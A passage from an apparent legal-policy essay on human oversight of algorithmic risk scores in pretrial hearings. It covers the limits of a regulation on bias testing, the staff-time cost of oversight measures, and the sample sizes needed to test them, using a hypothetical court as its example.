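Under the regulation, this permission creates no duty to look for bias. A deployer that does not want to know whether its staff follow a tool more readily for some groups can therefore decline to collect the data and cite privacy. A legislature could instead require deployers to compare how staff follow the tool across groups in decisions about liberty, with the same safeguards.

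Cost limits what a general rule can require. Laux and Ruschemeier call testing each oversight arrangement a possible gold standard, but doubt that European lawmakers or standards bodies would require it for every high-risk system. Some measures take much less staff time than others. The invented court already calculates the scores and records missed hearings, so withholding 2,000 printouts would require little beyond an analyst's time. Lengthening all 20,000 hearings from five minutes to ten would take nearly 1,700 extra hours of judges' time a year, about the annual hours of one full-time judge.

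A small court that held 2,000 hearings and withheld the score in 200 would have a margin of error of about 6.7 points on the release rate, too wide to detect most of the effects researchers have found. To get a more precise estimate, it would have to run the test for many years or pool its results with other courts that use the same tool and the same recommendations.
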